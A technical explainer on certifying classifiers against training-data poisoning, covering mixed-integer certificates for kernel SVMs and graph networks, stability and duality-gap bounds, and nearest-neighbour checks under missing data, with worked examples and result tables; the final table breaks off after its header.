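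### Why do the ratios level off?

On several datasets, the collective ratio falls quickly at first, hardly changes between about 15 and 30 percent, and then falls again. The plateau is almost perfectly flat on Polblogs. The GCN has no clear plateau on two-class Citeseer, and neither does SGC on the synthetic graphs. Sabanayagam and colleagues do not identify the cause. They could produce a plateau by adding edges to the synthetic graphs, but the network that ignores the edges sometimes has one too.

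One possible explanation is that a few label flips are enough to make the model assign every node to the same class. The adversary would choose the class predicted less often, so only that class's predictions would stay the same. The certified ratio would then equal that class's share of the predictions, which is at most half. In a random sample of 50 nodes from two equally common classes, the smaller class makes up about 44 percent on average, close to the plateaus on Polblogs and two-class Cora-ML. To lower the ratio further, the adversary would have to reverse the predictions for both classes at once, which may take many more flips.

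This would also explain why no prediction is certain on two-class Cora-ML at 20 percent, since one set of label flips could turn all predictions positive and another could turn them all negative. Extra edges could make this more likely because averaging over more neighbours makes the nodes more alike, and an SVM without an offset tends to predict the larger class when all kernel values are similar. We could test this explanation by checking whether the flips the solver finds leave only one predicted class.

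When half the labels can be flipped, the ratio can't stay on a plateau above 50 percent. Take two opposite sets of labels, each with half the labels flipped. Every prediction changes under at least one of them, so at least one set changes half or more of the predictions. The ratios in the table are far lower at that level, at most 17.2 percent.

### Running time

An individual certificate for two-class Cora-ML took a few seconds to a few minutes to compute. The collective certificate took 4.2 hours on average, and up to three days in rare cases, and used up to 25 gigabytes of memory. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider LabelCert practical only for datasets with a few hundred training points. The largest training set in the original experiments, from Citeseer with all six classes, has 120 labels.

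For the smallest datasets, retraining on every possible set of labels may be faster. With 20 labels, there are only 6,196 ways to flip at most four, although Sabanayagam and colleagues describe retraining as infeasible beyond one or two flips. If training an SVM on 20 examples takes a millisecond, training on all 6,196 sets of labels would take about six seconds, and the resulting models would give both the individual and the collective certificates for every test node. Training on all 2^20 possible sets of labels would take under 20 minutes.

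The count grows quickly, however. With 40 labels, a size also tested on synthetic graphs, there are about 100 million ways to flip at most eight. With 120 labels and six classes, there are about 35 million ways to change exactly three. LabelCert is therefore most useful for training sets that are too large for enumeration but small enough for the solver.

### A faster certificate for several classes

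With K classes, there is one SVM per class, as in the small-C certificate. The exact program has to track all K SVMs at once, because changing a label from one class to another affects two of them. It has 3Km + K − 1 binary variables, or 2,165 for Citeseer.

Their faster version solves K separate programs with 3m binary variables each (360 for Citeseer). One program finds the lowest possible score for the predicted class, and each of the others finds the highest possible score for one rival. The prediction is certain if the predicted class's lowest score is above every rival's highest score. This certificate is sound but incomplete, because the optimal flips can differ between programs and there may be no single set of labels that produces all these scores.

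On Citeseer, the faster version lost little certified accuracy. The comparison covers four networks and four flip budgets from 1 to 5 percent. The exact certified accuracy is above zero in eight of these 16 cases. The faster version matches it in six of them and is 0.6 percentage points lower in the other two. Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest that the best attack usually moves labels from the predicted class to its closest rival. The same flips then lower one score and raise the other, so allowing different flips in each program helps the adversary little.

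The comparison covers only a narrow range because certified accuracy falls quickly. For the GCN, it drops from 66 percent to 10.7 percent after one flip among the 120 labels, and to zero after two.

The exact program didn't finish in a reasonable time on Cora-ML with all seven classes, although Cora-ML has fewer labels than Citeseer. Sabanayagam and colleagues attribute this to the larger values of C, which were 0.003 to 0.004 for Cora-ML and 0.0001 for Citeseer. The faster version took about 20 minutes per node on average and up to six hours in rare cases.

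## Certificates for kernel SVMs with perturbed training inputs

LabelCert needs a fixed kernel matrix, so it does not work when the training inputs may be wrong. Changing one input changes every kernel value that involves it, and the optimality conditions multiply these values by the unknown dual weights. QPCert, which Gosch and colleagues developed before LabelCert and published in 2025, handles this by computing a range for each kernel value in advance. This again gives a mixed-integer linear program, and the resulting certificates are sound but incomplete.

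### Replacing products with ranges

Suppose we trust the labels, but some of the m training inputs may have moved by up to δ. The optimality conditions are the same as for LabelCert, except that the products are now α_j k(x′_i, x′_j), where x′_i and x′_j are the moved inputs. We can't use Sabanayagam and colleagues' exact constraints for these products, because they require one factor to take only two values, and a kernel value can lie anywhere in a range.

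QPCert first finds a lower limit L_ij and an upper limit H_ij for each kernel value. It then replaces each product with a new variable Z_ij and minimises ŷ · Σ_i y_i Z_ti, where t is the test input, subject to

- α_j L_ij ≤ Z_ij ≤ α_j H_ij;
- Σ_j y_i y_j Z_ij = 1 + u_i − v_i;
- the same limits and big-M switches for α_i, u_i and v_i as in LabelCert.

If the minimum is above zero, the prediction is certain. The labels are fixed, so each example needs only its two switches, which gives 2m binary variables instead of 3m. There are also about m² continuous variables Z_ij.

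This replacement adds no looseness of its own. If α_j is above zero, any allowed Z_ij equals α_j times some number between L_ij and H_ij, so the program solves exactly the problem in which every kernel value varies freely within its own range. All the looseness comes from the ranges and from letting the kernel values vary independently.

According to Gosch and colleagues, Mei and Zhu had already reduced the bilevel problem for SVMs in 2015 to a single-level problem with products of unknowns. They solved it only approximately, to generate attacks, and attacks cannot prove that a prediction is certain.

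### Ranges for the linear kernel

For a linear kernel, the limits follow from expanding an inner product. If the inputs x and z move by a and b, the new kernel value is

(x + a)·(z + b) = x·z + a·z + x·b + a·b.

Suppose each of the d coordinates can move by at most δ. Then a·z is at most δ‖z‖₁ in size, where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of z's coordinates. Similarly, x·b is at most δ‖x‖₁ and a·b is at most dδ². Lemma 1 of Gosch and colleagues adds these up, so the kernel value changes by at most

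δ‖x‖₁ + δ‖z‖₁ + dδ².

Take the inputs (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and let each coordinate move by up to 0.1. Both inputs have ‖·‖₁ = 1, so the kernel value is within 0.5 ± (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.02), or between 0.28 and 0.72. If we trust (1, 0), only one of the 0.1 terms remains and the range is 0.5 ± 0.1.

The inputs (1.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.6) attain the upper limit of 0.72, but no allowed inputs attain the lower limit. The lowest possible value is 0.30, at (0.9, −0.1) and (0.4, 0.6). Because the coordinates vary independently, we can find the exact range with just as little computation by adding the smallest product in each coordinate to get the minimum and the largest to get the maximum.

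The term dδ² matters when there are many features. With 384 features, it is about 0.04 for δ = 0.01 but 3.84 for δ = 0.1. If δ instead limits the straight-line distance that each input can move, this term is δ², and the range in the example is 0.5 ± 0.18.

For an input's kernel value with itself, the two moves are the same, so a·b cannot be negative and the lower limit omits the last term. The kernel value of (0.5, 0.5) with itself is therefore 0.5 without perturbation and between 0.3 and 0.72 with it.

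### Ranges for other kernels

For a neural tangent kernel, we pass these ranges through the kernel's formula. Consider a wide network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Let σ = x·z + 1, let s be the square root of (‖x‖² + 1)(‖z‖² + 1), and let c = σ/s, the cosine of an angle. The kernel value is

σ κ₀(c) + s κ₁(c),

where κ₀(c) = 1 − arccos(c)/π and κ₁(c) = c κ₀(c) + √(1 − c²)/π.

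In the example, σ is 1.5 and the kernel value is about 2.78. Lemma 1 bounds σ between 1.28 and 1.72 and s between about 1.53 and 1.95. The cosine is therefore at least 0.66, and its computed upper limit is above 1, so we cap it at 1. The first term then lies between 0.93 and 1.72. The second term increases with both σ and s, so its limits are 1.31 and 1.74. Adding the limits of the two terms bounds the kernel value between 2.24 and 3.46, whereas the inputs can produce only values between about 2.37 and 3.20.

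Gosch and colleagues bound the second term more loosely. They bound the two parts of κ₁ separately, using the smallest cosine in one and the largest in the other. In the example, this reduces the second term's lower limit from 1.31 to 0.73.

A graph neural network also averages over neighbouring nodes. Since the averaging weights are not negative, averaging the lower limits gives a new lower limit, and likewise for the upper limits. Because of the averaging, one perturbed node can affect the kernel values of all its neighbours, so even an unlabelled node can influence training.

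The program works for any kernel, but Gosch and colleagues derive ranges only for neural tangent kernels. For an RBF kernel, we need the smallest and largest distances between two inputs. If both inputs can move by up to δ in each coordinate, each coordinate difference can grow or shrink by up to 2δ, but not below zero. The inputs in the example differ by 0.5 in each coordinate, so these differences can range from 0.3 to 0.7 and the squared distance from 0.18 to 0.98. With γ = 1, the kernel value of 0.61 can range from 0.38 to 0.84. These limits are exact. An input's kernel value with itself is always 1.

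The same program can handle missing values. A missing value known to lie between 2 and 4 is equivalent to a recorded value of 3 that can change by up to 1 in either direction. QPCert could then prove individual predictions certain even when the model changes with the missing values, which the test for a certain model cannot do. Gosch and colleagues did not try QPCert on incomplete data.

### Kernel matrices that no dataset produces

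Moving one input changes a whole row and column of the kernel matrix together. With an RBF kernel, for instance, an input cannot move close to one of two neighbouring points and far from the other. QPCert allows such impossible combinations because it treats each kernel value separately. It can even give k(x_i, x_j) and k(x_j, x_i) different values, although the two are always equal.

The example on a line from the first section shows the effect. With the constant second feature, only two kernel values depend on the positive example's unknown position p: that of the positive example with itself, which we call q = p² + 1, and its kernel value with the test point x, which we call r = px + 1. With C at 1.5 or more, solving for the dual weights gives a score of

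2(r − 1)/(q − 1) − 1.

If p is between 2 and 4, the lowest score for a positive x combines the smallest r, from p = 2, with the largest q, from p = 4, although no position of the positive example produces both values. This gives x/4 − 1, so QPCert certifies the prediction only if x is above 4, even though every point above 2 is certainly positive.

The table shows how this looseness depends on the range of p.

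| Range of p | Certainly positive above | Certified above |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 to 3.1 | 1.55 | 1.66 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 1.75 | 2.45 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 4 |

The ranges of q and r are exact here, so better limits on individual kernel values would not help. Gosch and colleagues prove that their limits are tight for networks without non-linear activations, meaning that some data attain the limit for any given entry, but a single dataset may not attain all the limits together.

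### An exact certificate for small C

The looseness disappears when every dual weight equals C. Mohgaonkar and colleagues showed, for label changes, that this happens when C is small enough. Their argument also works for moved inputs if their condition on the kernel matrix holds for every possible matrix, as it always does with an RBF kernel and C = 1/n.

The score is then C Σ_i y_i k(x′_i, x). If the test input is fixed, each term depends on only one training input, so we can minimise each term separately without an integer program. The certificate is exact if the ranges are exact.

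For example, suppose an SVM with an RBF kernel, γ = ln 2 and C = ½ is trained on a positive example at 0 and a negative one at 2. In the worst case for a test point at 0.5, both examples move left, which takes the positive one farther from the test point and brings the negative one closer. If each can move by up to 0.4, they can reach −0.4 and 1.6, where their kernel values with the test point are 0.57 and 0.43, so the prediction is certainly positive. If each can move by up to 0.6, they can reach −0.6 and 1.4, where the kernel values are 0.43 and 0.57, so the prediction can become negative.

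If at most r inputs have moved, we can sort the examples by how much each could lower the score, as we did for labels. But in a graph neural network, one moved node can change several terms at once, so minimising each term separately is sound but may not be exact.

### Why verified examples matter

Gosch and colleagues assume that some of the nodes have been verified as clean. If the kernel ignores the graph, its values between verified inputs stay fixed. For instance, if 16 of 80 training examples are unverified, 64 percent of the entries in the kernel matrix cannot change. If all 80 are unverified, every entry has a range of possible values.

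The assumption matters because QPCert does not limit how many unverified inputs can be perturbed. An adversary may control only a few nodes, but if we don't know which ones, the program has to account for perturbations to all the unverified nodes at once. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the certificate far too pessimistic when most of the data are unverified.

LabelCert avoids this problem by counting the flipped labels inside the program. QPCert could count moved inputs similarly, by adding a binary variable for each unverified input that switches its range on or off. Because these variables are 0 or 1, linear constraints can express their products with the dual weights exactly. But the extra variables would probably make the program take longer to solve.

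### Experiments on graphs

Gosch and colleagues tested QPCert on graph neural networks in four settings.

| Setting | Inputs that may move |
|---|---|
| Poison labeled | Labeled nodes |
| Poison unlabeled | Unlabeled nodes, which may include the test node |
| Backdoor labeled | Labeled nodes and the test node |
| Backdoor unlabeled | Unlabeled nodes and the test node |

In each setting, they exposed between 1 and 100 percent of the nodes that the adversary could attack and treated the rest as verified. A result for 20 percent therefore assumes that we know which 20 percent are at risk, and does not cover an adversary who can pick any 20 percent.

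Each synthetic graph has 200 nodes, 80 of them labeled. δ is a fraction of the distance between the class means in each feature. In the two-class version of Cora-ML, each paper's features are 384 numbers that a language model computed from its abstract.

Even when the adversary could change the features of every labeled node, QPCert certified some correct predictions on both datasets. A certificate against arbitrary changes would certify none in this setting, since the adversary could replace the whole labeled training set. The graph networks had much higher certified accuracy than an ordinary network that ignores the edges. One likely reason is that averaging dilutes each change. If a node's features count for a fifth of its average, moving them by δ moves the average by δ/5.

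The comparison is less direct when only unlabeled nodes can move. An ordinary network doesn't train on these nodes, so poisoning them can't change its model. Its certified accuracy still falls slightly because some test nodes move. With 20 percent of the unlabeled nodes exposed on the synthetic graphs, the graph networks still had higher certified accuracy until δ reached about 0.2. Part of this lead comes from ordinary accuracy, because certified accuracy counts only correct predictions and Gosch and colleagues designed these graphs so that good accuracy requires both the features and the edges.

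Extra edges helped for δ below about 0.05 and hurt above it. This fits the idea of dilution, since a node with more neighbours averages over more features but is also more likely to have an exposed neighbour. On the largest graph, 4,660 Wikipedia articles in two classes, exposing just 2 percent of the unlabeled nodes could sharply reduce the graph networks' certified accuracy.

Comparisons between networks are uncertain for two other reasons. SGC, the graph network without non-linear activations, did especially well, but Gosch and colleagues suspect that this may be because its certificate is tighter. They also found that C had little effect on accuracy but could strongly affect certified accuracy. To make the results comparable, they set C to 0.01 for every network on the synthetic graphs, but each network has its own kernel, and the same C regularises more strongly when the kernel values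 are smaller.

Certifying a node took between several seconds and a minute on the synthetic graphs and two-class Cora-ML. With all seven classes of Cora-ML and 140 labeled nodes, it took between a minute and 10 hours, so Gosch and colleagues certified only 100 test nodes. They solved a separate program for each class, as in the faster version of LabelCert. The certified radii were smaller than with two classes. When 5 percent of the unlabeled nodes were exposed, SGC was the only graph network that did better than the ordinary network.

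These results are for infinitely wide networks. For a network whose narrowest hidden layer has h units, the difference between its score and the SVM's is on the order of ln h/√h with high probability. The certificate therefore also holds for the network with high probability if the network is wide enough.

### Comparing the certificate with attacks

To estimate how loose QPCert is, Gosch and colleagues attacked the SVM with APGD, which repeatedly changes the training inputs in the direction that most harms the prediction. They computed that direction by differentiating through the SVM's training. A prediction is not certain if an attack succeeds against it, so the true share of certain predictions lies between the share that QPCert certifies and the share that withstands the attack.

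On the synthetic graphs with 20 percent of the nodes exposed, the two shares were close for small δ, but the gap between them widened as δ grew, for both labeled and unlabeled nodes. Gosch and colleagues attribute the gap to the separate ranges for the kernel values. The example on the line has the same pattern, with a bound that is 7 percent too strict for the narrowest range and 100 percent for the widest. But some of the gap may come from the attack, since a gradient-based search can miss the worst change.

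### Keeping the inputs in the program

A tighter certificate has to account for the inputs that produce the kernel values. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) does this for models trained by gradient descent. Its program has a variable for every uncertain feature and label, and includes every training step as a constraint. The program keeps the products of continuous variables, so it needs a solver that can handle quadratic constraints. The solver uses branch and bound, so its bounds approach the true worst case. A binary variable for each example records whether the adversary changed it, so no one has to verify examples in advance.

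This method certifies one training run with a fixed starting point and order of examples, rather than the SVM's optimum, so it does not tighten QPCert itself. For a linear SVM, however, we could apply the same idea to the optimality conditions by treating the inputs as variables and keeping their products with the dual weights. An RBF kernel would be harder because its exponential is not quadratic.

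Certification takes a lot of computation even for small linear models. On a synthetic dataset with 100 training points and nine features per point, the solver could prove within an hour that an attack was optimal only when the adversary could flip at most five labels. For larger budgets, it still gave a sound bound. On 80 examples from the Iris dataset of flower measurements, Sosnin and colleagues let the adversary replace eight examples entirely. They reported no experiment in which features could move only a small distance, the case QPCert covers. In their experiments, earlier methods that use looser bounds on each training step certified no test predictions.

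There are options between these extremes. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) compares several relaxations on an SVM with ten parameters and cubic features, solving for a few training steps at a time. The choice of relaxation strongly affected the running time and the tightness of the bounds on the parameters. The bounds were looser when the adversary could change features than when it could only remove examples.

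## Bounding how far a retrained kernel model can move

LabelCert and QPCert search for the worst possible dataset, which limits them to small training sets. A faster certificate instead bounds how far retraining can move the model. If every possible retrained model lies within a distance R of the current one, the score at x cannot change by more than R‖Φ(x)‖, so the prediction is certain if the absolute value of the score exceeds this bound. This takes one training run and works for any kernel.

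### The basic bound

Let w be the current SVM and w′ the one we would get after changing the training set. Let P′ be the training objective on the changed data, ½‖w‖² plus C times the hinge losses. The term ½‖w‖² makes P′ strongly convex, which means that it rises above each of its tangents by at least half the squared distance from the point of contact. If g is a subgradient of P′ at w, then

P′(w′) ≥ P′(w) + g·(w′ − w) + ½‖w′ − w‖².

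Since w′ minimises P′, we also have P′(w) ≥ P′(w′) + ½‖w′ − w‖². Adding the two inequalities gives

‖w′ − w‖² ≤ −g·(w′ − w) ≤ ‖g‖ ‖w′ − w‖,

so the model moves by at most ‖g‖.

The current model is optimal for the old data, so w = Σ_i α_i y_i Φ(x_i). In the subgradient at w, the terms for unchanged examples cancel, which leaves

g = Σ (α_i y_i Φ(x_i) − β_i y′_i Φ(x′_i)),

where the sum runs over the replaced examples and (x′_i, y′_i) is the replacement for example i. The number β_i is C if the replacement has a margin below 1 under the current model and 0 if its margin is above 1. At exactly 1, we can choose any value in between.

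Let κ² be the largest value of k(x, x), so every Φ(x) has length at most κ. Since α_i and β_i are at most C, each replaced example adds at most 2Cκ to the length of g. Replacing r examples therefore moves the model by at most 2rCκ and changes any score by at most 2rCκ².

With an RBF kernel, κ = 1. If C = 0.1 and the score is 0.9, replacing four examples changes the score by at most 0.8, so the prediction is certain. The bound for five replacements is 1.0, which exceeds the score. Removing an example adds only the α_i term to the bound, so the same prediction remains certain after eight removals.

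Bounds of this kind come from research on algorithmic stability, which studies how much a learner's output depends on any one training example. Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009), in *Learning in a Large Function Space*, prove one for kernel SVMs so that they can protect privacy by adding enough random noise to the weights to hide the influence of any one person's record. Their bound is twice as large as the one above because their proof discards half of the squared distance.

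The argument requires an SVM without an offset, because the objective is not strongly convex in the offset. If every label is positive, for example, w = 0 is optimal with any offset of 1 or more, so nothing limits how far the offset can move.

### Using the training data to tighten the bound

The basic bound depends only on r, C and κ, so it is the same whichever examples change. It covers the case in which every replaced example has the largest possible dual weight and all the changes push the score in the same direction. This can happen with an RBF kernel and C = 1/n. Every dual weight is then C, so flipping the labels of r positive examples located at the test input lowers its score by 2rC. A tighter bound has to use more information about the data.

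Okumura, Suzuki and Takeuchi (2018), in *Quick sensitivity analysis for incremental data modification*, first published in 2015, use the direction of g as well as its length. The inequality ‖w′ − w‖² + g·(w′ − w) ≤ 0 puts w′ in a ball with centre w − ½g and radius ½‖g‖, half the radius of the ball around w. They assume a differentiable loss, such as the logistic or squared hinge loss, but the derivation above requires only a subgradient, so it also covers the ordinary hinge loss.

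Okumura and colleagues compute this ball for one known change to the data. A certificate has to cover every change within the budget, but we can get one from their ball by bounding the effect of each example separately. Replacing example i lowers the guaranteed value of ŷ · f(x) by at most

½α_i(κ² + ŷ y_i k(x_i, x)) + Cκ².

The first term accounts for removing the old example, and the second accounts for the worst possible replacement, which is an example of the opposite class at the test input. We compute the total of the two terms for every training example and subtract the r largest totals from the original score.

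Suppose again that C = 0.1 and the score is 0.9 with an RBF kernel, and that no training example has a kernel value above 0.5 with the test input. Each replacement then lowers the score by at most 0.075 + 0.1 = 0.175. Five replacements lower it by at most 0.875, so the prediction withstands five replacements instead of four. Replacing an example with a dual weight of zero lowers the score by at most 0.1.

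If only labels can change, the replacement for example i has the same input and the opposite label, and its contribution to the bound falls to ½(α_i + β_i)(κ² + ŷ y_i k(x_i, x)).

### Inputs that move only slightly

The bound is much smaller if each input can move only a short distance and keeps its label. For an RBF kernel, moving an input by δ moves its image in the feature space by

√(2 − 2exp(−γδ²)),

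which is about 0.1 when γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. If the example's margin under the current model is below 1 both before and after the move, α_i and β_i both equal C. The example then contributes only C times this distance to ‖g‖, or 0.01 when C = 0.1, compared with 0.2 for an arbitrary replacement. If its margin is above 1 both before and after, it contributes nothing.

The difficult examples are those with a margin of exactly 1. Suppose one of them has a dual weight of 0.05 when C = 0.1. A tiny move can push its margin just below 1, which makes β_i equal to 0.1, or just above 1, which makes it 0. Either way, g has a length of about 0.05, however small the move. The objective changes only slightly, so a bound based on its value can be tighter.

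### The duality gap

For any weights w and any dual weights α between 0 and C, the optimal value on the changed data lies between the dual objective D′(α) and the primal objective P′(w). The duality gap G = P′(w) − D′(α) is therefore an upper bound on the excess loss of w. The retrained weights w′ then lie within √(2G) of w, by the same argument that gave certain predictions from approximately certain models.

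Hanada, Sakuma and colleagues (2016), in *Efficiently Bounding Optimal Solutions after Small Data Modification*, evaluate the gap at the old model and its old dual weights. On the old data, this gap is zero. On the changed data, it is

G = C · (the increase in total hinge loss) + ½(‖v‖² − ‖w‖²),

where v = Σ_i α_i y′_i Φ(x′_i) is the weight vector that the old dual weights give on the new data. In the example with a margin of exactly 1, suppose that ‖w‖ = 1 and the input's image moves by 0.001. The gap is then at most about 0.00005, so the model moves by at most about 0.01 instead of 0.05.

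We can also choose new dual weights for the changed examples. If we use the β_i from the basic bound, the gap G is exactly ½‖g‖² and the radius √(2G) equals ‖g‖. The best choice of dual weights therefore gives a bound at least as tight as the basic one. Hanada and colleagues re-optimise only the weights most affected by the change and prove that this always tightens the bound unless those weights are already optimal.

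The gap also limits the distance between w′ and v. Combining the two limits gives a ball centred halfway between w and v, with a squared radius of G − ¼‖w − v‖². Okumura and colleagues use this ball with the β_i as dual weights.

### How often the bounds settle a prediction

Okumura and colleagues tested their bound on linear logistic regression. They added or removed a small share of the training examples and counted the test inputs for which the bound determined the updated model's prediction without retraining. The table shows the percentage of such inputs when the changes amounted to 1 percent of the training set.

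| Dataset | Training examples | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a9a | 32,561 | 96.54 | 99.50 | 100 |
| ijcnn | 49,990 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| cod-rna | 59,535 | 99.86 | 100 | 99.98 |
| kdd2010 | over 8 million | 99.87 | 99.99 | 99.99 |

On kdd2010 with λ = 0.01, computing the bounds took 0.35 seconds, while updating the model took 167.

Each of these percentages measures the effect of particular changes to the data, averaged over 30 runs, rather than the worst changes an adversary could find, so they are not certified accuracies or shares of predictions that are certain. Unrelated changes make contributions to g that partly cancel, whereas an adversary would choose changes whose contributions add up. The training objective averages the losses and weights the penalty by λ, which corresponds to C = 1/(λn). With λ = 0.01, the basic bound for removing any 1 percent of the examples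 is therefore about κ², whatever the size of the dataset. If inputs have length 1, a shift of that size is enough to flip any prediction with a score below 1.

Hanada and colleagues tested the gap bound on linear SVMs with a smoothed hinge loss. They replaced randomly chosen entries, whole rows or whole columns of the data with random values. On a dataset with 8.4 million examples and 20 million features, the bound determined over 99.9 percent of test labels. The share was lower on smaller datasets, especially after changes to 100 rows, and partial re-optimisation helped most there. Computing the bound took at most 6 percent of the retraining time, even though retraining started from the old solution.

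Strong regularisation helped in both sets of experiments. Hanada and colleagues scaled every input to length 1 and used values of λ up to 1. At λ = 1, C is 1/n, which is small enough that sorting gives exact certificates against label changes for an ordinary SVM without an offset.

### Which bounds extend to kernels

The method of Hanada and colleagues requires either a strongly convex penalty or a smooth loss, so it covers the ordinary hinge loss with the usual penalty. For linear models, the number of operations is proportional to the number of changed entries. *Generalized Low-Rank Update* (Hanada, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to adding and removing examples or features. With d features, removing one example takes on the order of d operations.

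Both papers state their results for linear models, but the ball around w exists in any feature space. Okumura and colleagues note that their bound also works with kernels. We can't store w explicitly when the feature space has infinitely many dimensions, so finding the margin of a changed example takes one kernel value per support vector. Computing the length of g takes the kernel values among the old and new versions of the changed examples. The amount of computation therefore grows with the number of support vectors, but it is still usually far less than retraining needs. The bounds on individual weights in the papers by Hanada and colleagues do not extend to kernels, because they need explicit features.

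Zhai, Gu and colleagues (*Safe Sample Screening for Robust Support Vector Machine*, 2019) write a gap bound entirely in terms of kernel values. They use it to speed up training by discarding examples that cannot be support vectors, not to certify predictions. Their SVM has an offset. For the reason given earlier, we can rely on this kind of bound only if we drop the offset.

The closest published test of a non-linear model is a leave-one-out experiment by Okumura and colleagues, which predicts each example with a model trained on all the others. They built features from RBF kernel values at 100 randomly chosen training points. On a dataset of 16,100 examples, choosing an SVM's settings this way took over three days with ordinary retraining, and about 29 hours when they used the bounds and stopped each remaining training run as soon as the predicted class was clear. This task is much easier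 than certifying against every possible change, because only one known example is missing each time.

### Compared with integer programming

Once we have trained the SVM, the sorted version of the bound takes n kernel values and one sort per test input, or on the order of n log n operations. This makes it practical for tens of thousands of examples. The bound also covers examples that an adversary replaces entirely. It limits how many examples can change but, unlike QPCert, doesn't require anyone to verify the rest.

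These bounds can fail to certify predictions that are certain. In the LabelCert example with two training points and C = 1, the prediction at −1 is certain if we trust the label at 0. Its score is 0.375, but the basic bound allows the score to fall by 2, and the sharper bound for a label flip still allows a fall of 0.89. So neither bound certifies the prediction, although the integer program does.

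A large C makes the basic bound looser. Once C is large enough for an SVM to fit its training data with every margin at least 1, raising C further doesn't change the model. The basic bound still grows in proportion to C, because it is calculated with the full dual weight C for each new example, although retraining may give the example far less. With an RBF kernel and C of 0.5 or more, the basic bound cannot certify a score of 1 against even one replacement.

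Lowering C stops helping once C is small enough for sorting to be exact. Below that threshold, the scores and the bound both shrink in proportion to C, so the number of certified changes stays the same. The distance bound is therefore most useful when C is somewhat above the threshold or when inputs can move only slightly.

We can combine the two approaches by applying the distance bound to every test input and running an integer program only on those it leaves undecided. The bound can also shrink that program. If no retrained model is farther than R from the current one, an unchanged example has a dual weight of 0 in every possible model if its current margin is above 1 + Rκ, and a dual weight of C if its current margin is below 1 − Rκ. This fixes both switches in advance for examples we trust. *Distributionally Robust Safe Screening* (2024) develops a similar test for training sets in which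 the weight of each example is uncertain, using the duality gap to identify examples that cannot affect the model.

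## Nearest neighbours, decision trees and neural networks

In a kernel SVM, one uncertain training example can change the dual weight of every other example. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no weights to fit. It compares the test input with every training example, takes the K most similar ones and predicts the majority class among them. Its decision boundary can be very irregular, but when there are two classes, Karlaš and colleagues can check exactly whether a prediction is certain, and the check takes little more time than computing the similarities.

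### Checking a nearest-neighbour prediction

Karlaš and colleagues assume that the labels are known and that each incomplete example has a finite list of candidate versions. With two classes, the repair most favourable to a positive prediction gives each positive example its candidate most similar to the test input, and each negative example its least similar candidate. If any repair leads to a positive prediction, this one does too, because each choice can only help positive examples get into the K nearest or keep negative ones out. A negative prediction is therefore certain exactly when this repair still leads to one.

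This algorithm, MinMax, needs only the highest and lowest similarity for each example. With N examples and M candidates each, it takes on the order of NM + N log K operations.

The following example has the same structure as one by Karlaš and colleagues. Each training example has two candidates, so there are eight repairs.

| Training example | Class | Possible distances from the test input |
|---|---|---|
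| A | Positive | 2 or 6 |
| B | Positive | 4 or 5 |
| C | Negative | 1 or 3 |

With K = 1, the best repair for the positive class puts A at 2, B at 4 and C at 3. A is then the nearest, so a positive prediction is possible. The best repair for the negative class puts C at 1, so a negative prediction is also possible, and neither is certain. If A's shorter distance were 3.5 instead of 2, C would be the nearest in every repair and the negative prediction would be certain. With K = 3, all three examples vote whatever their distances, so the positive prediction is certain.

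MinMax can fail with more than two classes. Suppose K = 5 and, in some repair, the nearest neighbours are two examples of class A and one each of B, C and D, so A wins. MinMax moves the C and D examples as far away as possible. If two more examples of B then take their places, B wins by three votes to two, and MinMax wrongly rules out a win for A.

### Counting the repairs behind each class

A second algorithm, SortScan, counts the repairs that lead to each class, for any number of classes. With K = 1, a candidate is the nearest neighbour if every other example takes a candidate that is farther away. These choices are independent, so multiplying the number of farther candidates in each of the other examples gives the number of repairs in which that candidate is nearest.

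| Nearest candidate | Farther candidates of the other examples | Repairs | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| C at 1 | 2 for A, 2 for B | 4 | Negative |
| A at 2 | 2 for B, 1 for C | 2 | Positive |
| C at 3 | 1 for A, 2 for B | 2 | Negative |
| B at 4 or 5 | none for C | 0 | Positive |

Six repairs give a negative prediction and two give a positive one.

SortScan sorts all NM candidates by similarity and goes through them in order. Only one count changes from one candidate to the next, so SortScan can update the product without recomputing it. This takes on the order of NM log(NM) operations. With 1,000 examples that have five candidates each, there are about 10^699 repairs but only 5,000 similarities to sort.

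For larger K, SortScan treats each candidate in turn as the K-th nearest neighbour and counts the ways to fill the other K − 1 places. It counts them by dynamic programming, one example at a time, adding the number of ways that include the example among the K nearest to the number that leave it out. Karlaš and colleagues store the partial results in a binary tree, so that each new candidate changes only about log N of them. For a fixed number of classes, their detailed analysis gives a total running time on the order of NM(log(NM) + K² log N), although the paper's introduction has K in place of K².

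### Why these algorithms are fast

Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't minimise a loss, so a missing value in one example can't change the influence of another through training. Each example's similarity to the test input also depends only on its own repair. We can therefore choose the worst candidate for each example separately. The SVM with a very small C and an RBF kernel has the same two properties, which is why we could minimise its score one example at a time.

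The similarity function can be non-linear. MinMax also extends to missing values that lie anywhere in an interval, because it needs only the highest and lowest similarities. With Euclidean distance, we can find these one feature at a time, even if an example has several missing values. SortScan requires a finite list of candidates for each example, and this list grows quickly with the number of missing values. For example, three missing values with five options each give 125 candidates.

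Preprocessing can destroy this structure. For example, if we divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training set, the value we fill in for one missing entry affects the distance to every example. Choosing K on uncertain data also makes the examples interdependent, since different repairs could lead to different values of K.

Nearest-neighbour predictions also have a simple certificate against data poisoning. Inserting, deleting or replacing one training example changes at most one of the K neighbours, so it reduces the winning label's lead by at most two votes. If the vote is 8 to 1, three such changes cannot alter the prediction. This bound ignores distances, so it can fail to certify predictions that would stay the same when examples can move only slightly.

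### How much cleaning does certainty take?

Karlaš and colleagues used the counts to decide which incomplete examples a person should clean first. Their method, CPClean, treats all candidates as equally likely. It picks the example whose cleaning minimizes the expected uncertainty of the predictions on a validation set, and it stops when all those predictions are certain.

They tested it with K = 3 and 1,000 validation examples. BabyProduct has real missing values, which they filled in by searching the web, while the other three datasets have artificial ones. The first two columns of figures give test accuracy with simple imputation (means and most frequent values) and with the true data. The last column shows how much of that difference CPClean recovered after 20 percent of the incomplete examples were cleaned.

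| Dataset | Imputed | True data | Cleaned before all predictions were certain | Gap closed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
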